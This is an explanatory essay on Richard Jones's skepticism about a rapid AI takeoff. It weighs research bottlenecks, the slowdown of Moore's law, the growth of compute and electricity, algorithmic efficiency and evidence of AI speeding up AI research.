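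Real cycles probably have a minimum length. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while developing a better training method takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but the gains from that alone would soon run out. According to the paper, progress could therefore plausibly accelerate as AI shortened the cycle, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off.

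This resembles the pattern Jones saw in the industrial revolution, where the pace rose and then stopped rising. But it does not make a rapid takeoff unlikely. The paper points out that if AI merely made its own field move ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond. So the takeoff theorists could be right about the danger even if Jones is right about the shape of the growth curve.

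The shape of a growth curve also depends on the measure used. Thorstad notes that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in computers' chess ratings, and takes this as a sign that intelligence grows slowly. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Digital, material and biological technology

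In the 2015 post, Jones set aside a more basic objection, that no single number can describe technological progress in general. He had argued this in his 2014 lecture, published on Soft Machines. Some technologies speed up while others slow down, and a few go backwards as people retire and others forget what they knew. He divided innovation into three realms.

Innovation is fastest in the digital realm because starting out there costs little. By one account, all of Twitter ran for a time on a single laptop early on. Jones added that such companies depend on hardware and software that public and private laboratories spent decades developing.

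Jones argues that innovation in the material realm takes large sums of money over long periods. His main example is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Developing it on an industrial scale cost about $100 million at 1919 prices, or roughly $1 billion at 2014 prices, and the German government paid about half because it needed nitric acid for explosives. The process was worth far more than it cost, as Jones cites an estimate that more than half the world's people would starve without it.

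The biological realm is harder still because living things are very complex and can evolve resistance to human interventions, as bacteria do to antibiotics. The cost of developing a new drug had doubled about every nine years for sixty years, a roughly hundredfold increase, and had passed $1 billion around 2000. This is Jones's best evidence, because new drugs became harder to develop even as basic biology and its instruments advanced quickly.

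To measure progress across the whole economy, Jones used total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The economist Robert Gordon had shown that in the United States it grew fastest in the 1960s. By 2014 it was growing at a fifth of that rate. Because the measure is a leftover, it also includes changes that have little to do with invention, and a figure from 2014 cannot reflect today's AI. But the longer record also casts doubt on accelerating progress. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electric power, antibiotics and the computer. If the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, as Kurzweil holds, it is hard to see why growth stayed so steady.

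Richard Jones did not think the slowdown was inevitable. He blamed it partly on economies that reward small, quick improvements, and said that research spending on energy had collapsed worldwide after governments opened the industry to competition. This makes the slowdown weaker evidence of natural limits. If a lack of money and effort caused part of it, the cheap supply of capable researchers that AI companies hope to provide might reverse that part.

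### Whether AI could speed up everything else

Uneven progress would not by itself prevent an intelligence explosion. AI would need to accelerate only AI research, and the resulting systems could then work on drugs, materials and energy. Economists who study automation have closely examined this spread to other fields, and most of their doubts concern bottlenecks.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done. If a project has two equally long steps and one becomes instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and improving that step further cannot help. His model combines tasks in roughly this way, using an average that gives most weight to the slowest.

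He applies it to a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its budget on people and one-third on machines and other inputs. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. The laboratory could spend the machine money on people instead, which gives a factor of 1.5, and the machines' tasks would no longer slow the research, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest needed telescopes or centrifuges, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

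The results change greatly when AI also takes over the researchers' tasks. With infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of them makes research up to four times as fast, and automating 90 per cent makes it up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to do about half the tasks. How many kinds of task AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does each one. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics. Slow industries also hold back fast ones, which creates a second bottleneck across the economy.

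These figures depend on how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. His main estimate comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people, not machines. He also gives an example from his own field, economics, where a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better as a result.

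Charles Jones makes a similar point. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how long such "weak links" could delay an economic explosion. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the model has a true singularity, with infinite income around 2060. They used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic".

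Those two results are so far apart that the model does little to settle the matter. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to a talk by Charles Jones, accepts much of his reasoning but expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in his fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to come sooner. Even people who accept that slow tasks limit growth can disagree about how long any task will stay slow.

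Bottlenecks also offer less protection than they seem to. Charles Jones warns that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. A prosperous economy needs nearly every part to work, so someone who wants to do damage has to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

AI has made extraordinary progress in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859, was proved with AI the same year. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization.

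Theoretical physics has had similar surprises. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation from his former specialty. Physicists knew in principle how to do it, but it seemed to require too much computation. Anthropic's model Claude did it within about a month.

These results are strong evidence against any general rule that problems get harder faster than tools improve. In mathematics, the tools have solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But the results fit Richard Jones's division into realms quite well, and they don't show that the pace will keep rising. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made headway on fewer than a tenth, and the rest are probably harder.

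People also still play a large part in choosing the questions. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to find links between exact calculations in physics and more than a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. Many were correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions they cared about.

The gains in science as a whole are much smaller so far. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, analysed 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 British and American scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, about a sixth of a working week, and they put most of that time back into research. But many also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as ideas now arrive faster than laboratories can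 test them. The scientists also spend a lot of time checking what AI produces. The time saved is useful but falls far short of explosive growth.

How scientists use AI helps explain this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Faster reading and writing does not make cells grow faster. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its model matches leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Although Anthropic sells the model and so has a commercial reason to claim otherwise, it says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development lie in policy and operations.

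AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because most of its experiments are programs running on computers. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates that present AI could roughly double research output in statistics and in computer science, which includes AI research. If AI did every step that involves no physical work, output could rise fifteen- or sixteenfold. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, and Radar Digital (2026) notes in its summary that laboratory work holds back the gains in biology and chemistry. Even so, one of the lead authors of a report that includes a scenario with an increase this large is Benjamin Jones, an economist known for his work on bottlenecks.

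Jones's second premise is therefore a stronger reason to expect the effects of an intelligence explosion to be delayed than to expect no explosion at all. New drugs and materials would have to wait until robots could do the laboratory work or simulations were good enough to replace it. Better AI software would need neither, but the experiments that produce it require chips and electricity, which belong to Jones's slower material realm.

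## The physical basis of large AI models: Moore's law and the demand for computing power

Jones thinks that discussions of AI have neglected the chips it runs on. In his 2025 post *Moore's Law, past and future*, Jones asks whether the supply of computing power can keep up with what AI needs. He separates three things that people mean by Moore's law and judges each of them differently:

- Strictly, the law is about the number of transistors on a chip. Jones calls it an organising principle, which came true because the whole industry planned around it. It held roughly for fifty years, and he considers it over.
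- More loosely, people mean that computing power grows exponentially and gets cheaper. This was true from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, when computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year. Jones finds its present status "more arguable".
- Most loosely, the law stands for the idea that technology as a whole is accelerating. Jones calls this use "unhelpful", because different technologies advance at different rates.

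### Why transistors stopped getting faster and smaller

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel of silicon. Until the mid-2000s, making transistors smaller let engineers fit more of them on a chip and run each one faster. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, could continue only while the chip's heat stayed manageable.

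If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power each one uses is proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and its switching speed. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, which cancels the rise in speed, and the square of the voltage halves, so each transistor uses half as much power and the same area gives off as much heat as before.

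By the mid-2000s engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. At a constant voltage, each round of shrinking and speeding up transistors doubles the heat per square millimetre. Neil Thompson of MIT's computer science laboratory CSAIL compares the result to the wires of an electric heater, which would eventually melt. Chip makers kept adding transistors but could no longer make them much faster.

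Transistors kept shrinking for a while because engineers changed their shape. When the flat design reached its limit around 2012, engineers turned the channel on its side to form a fin, with the gate on both faces. In the "2 nm" generation, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began to introduce in 2025, nanowires replace the fin and the gate surrounds each wire completely.

Manufacturers also needed light with a shorter wavelength. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the wavelength limits how small the pattern can be. In the 2010s they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. By 2020 the leading factories had moved to extreme ultraviolet, at 13.5 nanometres. This light comes from a hot metal plasma, and only mirrors can focus it. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines, and each costs more than $100 million.

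Process names such as "2 nm" no longer describe any real dimension, and Jones treats them as marketing. He estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the spacing between wires by the spacing between gates. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and grew slightly more slowly until 2009. Fin-shaped transistors then kept the trend going for about another decade before density clearly levelled off.

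Doubling every 2.2 years for 20 years gives about 545 times the density, while doubling every five years gives only 16 times. The five-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast by Jones, but it shows why he says that "exponential growth with an increasing time constant isn't exponential any more".

The industry roadmap that the engineering body IEEE published in 2023 includes one more redesign. Around 2031, manufacturers would stack two transistors on top of each other, roughly doubling the density. After that, the roadmap adds more tiers of circuits but doesn't shrink them further. Adding tiers probably brings less benefit than shrinking did, because each tier needs more manufacturing steps and its heat has to escape through the others. The roadmap therefore supports Jones's claim that Moore's law in its strict form is coming to an end. Kurzweil also expected it to end, so they disagree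 only about what comes next.

### What could take over from shrinking

Nvidia's H100, which companies bought in huge numbers for AI, owes only a fraction of its improvement over earlier chips to smaller transistors. Much of the rest came from more efficient ways to represent numbers and do arithmetic. Manufacturers also mount several chips, including memory, on one piece of silicon with fast connections between them, a method called advanced packaging.

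Jones wonders whether these methods will bring diminishing returns, and number formats are one example of why they might. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 can do roughly twice as many calculations, but designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times. Shrinking transistors was unusual in that it kept working for decades.

A different technology could still replace the silicon transistor. Jones points out that current chips use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum. Under this limit, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Jones suggests that silicon has been so successful that it has crowded out alternatives, some of which may have advantages.

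This is a large concession to Kurzweil, who expects such a replacement. But Jones could reply, as he did about nanobots, that physics permits many things nobody will build soon. A replacement would have to compete with an industry that has spent half a century improving silicon.

### Whether supply is really linear

In the 1980s and 1990s the supply of computing power grew exponentially and people looked for ways to use it. Jones argues that AI has reversed this. Demand now grows exponentially, while companies meet it largely by buying more chips and putting them in huge data centres, an approach he calls "fundamentally linear".

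This is true of a company that buys the same number of chips every year. But if its purchases grow by a constant fraction each year, its stock of chips grows exponentially even if the chips don't improve. Jones's own figures from May 2025 show that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together invested $246 billion in AI in 2024, 63 per cent more than the year before.

AI developers' spending has grown even faster. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. In late 2023 Jones noted that training a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and asked whether cost would become a limit, but it had not become one by late 2026.

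One company can grow by taking chips that others would have bought, so the world's total stock is a better test. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham uses sales data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate that this stock will have the computing power of roughly 100 million H100 chips in 2030. He treats a doubling every year after that as a conservative extrapolation. This would be about twice as fast as Moore's law in its best years, so it is wrong to describe the current growth in supply as "linear".

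Jones is right, however, that demand has outrun supply. Sevilla (2026) estimated the world's capacity to run trained models in *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than this capacity, so supply can fall short even if it grows exponentially.

Spending on computing also can't keep compounding at these rates for long. If a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing quadrupled its spending each year, it would spend more than $2.5 trillion a year after three years. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, forecasts that such limits will show soon. It estimates that the largest models grew tenfold from 2025 to 2026, and that the next two tenfold increases will take two years and then four. This is one commenter's forecast, and a tenfold increase over four years would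 still be growth of 78 per cent a year.

OpenAI used some 200,000 graphics chips to create GPT-5, but adding chips does not always increase useful work proportionally. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many, which must constantly exchange data. The University of Edinburgh's *Advancing AI with dinner plate sized computer chips* describes this exchange as slow and energy-intensive. Edinburgh's researchers are working with chips the size of a dinner plate, which keep more of the exchange on a single piece of silicon.

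### Electricity, equipment and factories

The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. They used about 485 in 2025, so use would grow by roughly 16 per cent a year, and AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase. Computing can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more with the same energy, but a power supply growing by 16 per cent a year cannot support fourfold growth in computing for long.

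The agency attributes the limits on growth to delays in connecting data centres to the grid and to shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support. The packaging shortage weakens the hope that better ways of assembling chips will make up for transistors no longer shrinking.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that people could get round such limits by building the first million humanoid robots, which would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. In *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future*, on Soft Machines, Jones replies that the most advanced chip factories are already almost fully automated. Robots on wheels move each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps without anyone touching it. Replacing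 workers with humanoid robots would therefore change less than Altman supposes.

Jones adds that nobody can learn to build such a factory from the internet. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who have done it before, and TSMC keeps many of its methods as trade secrets. The company employs 84,000 people, more than 80 per cent of them graduates, and depends on suppliers such as ASML, which buys its lasers from Trumpf and its mirrors from Zeiss.

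This is a good reason to expect the physical side of an intelligence explosion to start slowly, but a less persuasive reason to expect a permanent obstacle. Jones himself expects manufacturers to record data from their machines and use it to train AI, and an AI trained on TSMC's own records would not have to rely on information from the internet.

### Better algorithms

Developers can also get more from the chips they have through algorithmic progress, which is improvement in AI methods that gives more capability from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI measured this by combining many models' capability scores with estimates of the computing used to train them, then separating the gains due to better software from those due to more computing. Using this approach, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At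 the old rate of Moore's law, transistor density took almost six years to improve that much.

The table sets these growth rates side by side. They measure different things, so they cannot simply be multiplied together.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1994–2002 | 37% | 2.2 years |
| Computing power, mid-1980s to mid-2000s | about 50% | 1.7 years |
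| AI investment by four large companies, 2023–24 | 63% | 17 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | fourfold | 6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | sixfold | 5 months |
| Data centres' electricity use, 2025–30 (projected) | 16% | 4.8 years |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power that training took.

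Jones briefly mentions software among the things that have kept computing power rising, but his post is mainly about hardware. If the best models improve mostly through better methods, slower progress in transistors is weak evidence of how fast AI will advance over the next few years. His worry about diminishing returns may still prove correct for algorithms, although a sixfold yearly gain shows no sign of it yet.

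Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use a great deal of computing.

### Whether a shortage of chips would slow self-improving software

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their own methods so quickly that the number of chips would hardly change in the meantime. The growth model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes computing power only for running digital researchers. If experiments also need computing power, a million digital researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

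METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

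Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing so that they can test their additional ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

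With this adjustment, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli says the result does not depend on this particular formula. AI arguably deserves some credit for the extra computing power, since AI made it worth buying. But the speed-up still needed the chips, which matters more for Jones's argument.

The formula can also be used to estimate what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Ten times as much research labour with the same computing power would speed up progress about 3.5 times. Fixed computing power would therefore greatly limit the speed-up from extra labour but would not cap it, since the formula has no upper limit. A millionfold increase in labour would make progress 2,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe if every idea still needs an experiment. The formula is probably more reliable for small changes than for the enormous ones that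 an intelligence explosion would involve.

A further difficulty is that some algorithms work well only at large scale. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run but fourfold in one with 100,000 times as much computing power. Past algorithmic progress would then be partly a result of growing computing power, and further progress would slow if that growth stopped.

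Davidson accepts that this counts against a software-only explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and that computing does not grow enough in that time to distort the result much. The companies have not published how they do this, and he asks them to release the data. His argument also applies less to estimates such as the sixfold figure, which compare models trained years apart.

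Thomas Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that governments or companies could ration computing power. They propose that AI developers use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research into more capable models, compared with 64 per cent in their example of a developer without a cap. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little to make one safe. If they are right, even a severe shortage of computing power for research would delay a takeoff but not prevent it.

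### Jones on AI since 2023

The Moore's law post is the main source for Jones's views on the limits of large AI models. His other writing on AI is mostly about its economic effects. In 2023 he set aside artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a subject "at the intersection of technology, biology and eschatology" (the study of the end of the world).

That remark comes from *Productivity and artificial intelligence*, on Soft Machines, where Jones asks why rapid progress in AI had not yet raised productivity. His example is the drug industry. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its problem was well defined and decades of public data were available. But the slowest step in making drugs was predicting whether molecules would work in patients, rather than finding ones that might, and researchers lacked good tests and models of disease for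 making those predictions. BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI to look for drugs, laid off 180 people after one of its candidate drugs failed in a clinical trial.

Jones described three scenarios in 2025, one of which was an intelligence explosion. In another, "Excel in prose", language models automate routine writing as spreadsheets automated bookkeeping, and productivity growth might double once businesses have adapted. In the third, "Crash and burn", models remain unreliable, competition destroys profits and a financial bubble bursts. Jones called the crash a contrarian view in May 2025, but by December he thought it had become mainstream. In his review of the year on Soft Machines, he wrote that nobody, "least of all me", knew how the story would turn out.

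"Excel in prose" already seems to underestimate AI in mathematics, but its prediction for medicine has held up better. Jones expected AI to provide useful medical tools but no dramatic shortcut, because too little is known about how living things work.

In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his Soft Machines review of Becker's book, Jones considered Becker perhaps too dismissive of language models. Jones expected them to speed up programming and disrupt internet search. But he agreed with Becker that the meaning of AGI had slipped. A decade earlier, people had assumed that an AGI would have some kind of consciousness and goals of its own, whereas Silicon Valley now often used the term for a machine that could do any economically productive work. He thought current systems were still a long way from the all-knowing oracle that Altman's rhetoric implied.

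This change of definition matters less for takeoff than Jones suggests, because a machine that could do all economically productive work could do AI research, whether or not it was conscious.

In the same review, Jones complains that extreme scenarios about the future distract from the problems that new technologies already cause. He also sees a more immediate contest over chips. American companies design them, but factories in Taiwan make them with Dutch tools, Intel has fallen behind TSMC, and China is making a huge national effort to produce its own. Jones had made a similar point about Britain in April 2023, when he wrote, in a passage quoted in Roblog's *What the UK should* (2023), that South Korea and Taiwan "rode the wave of the world's fastest developing technology" while Britain "sat on the sidelines".
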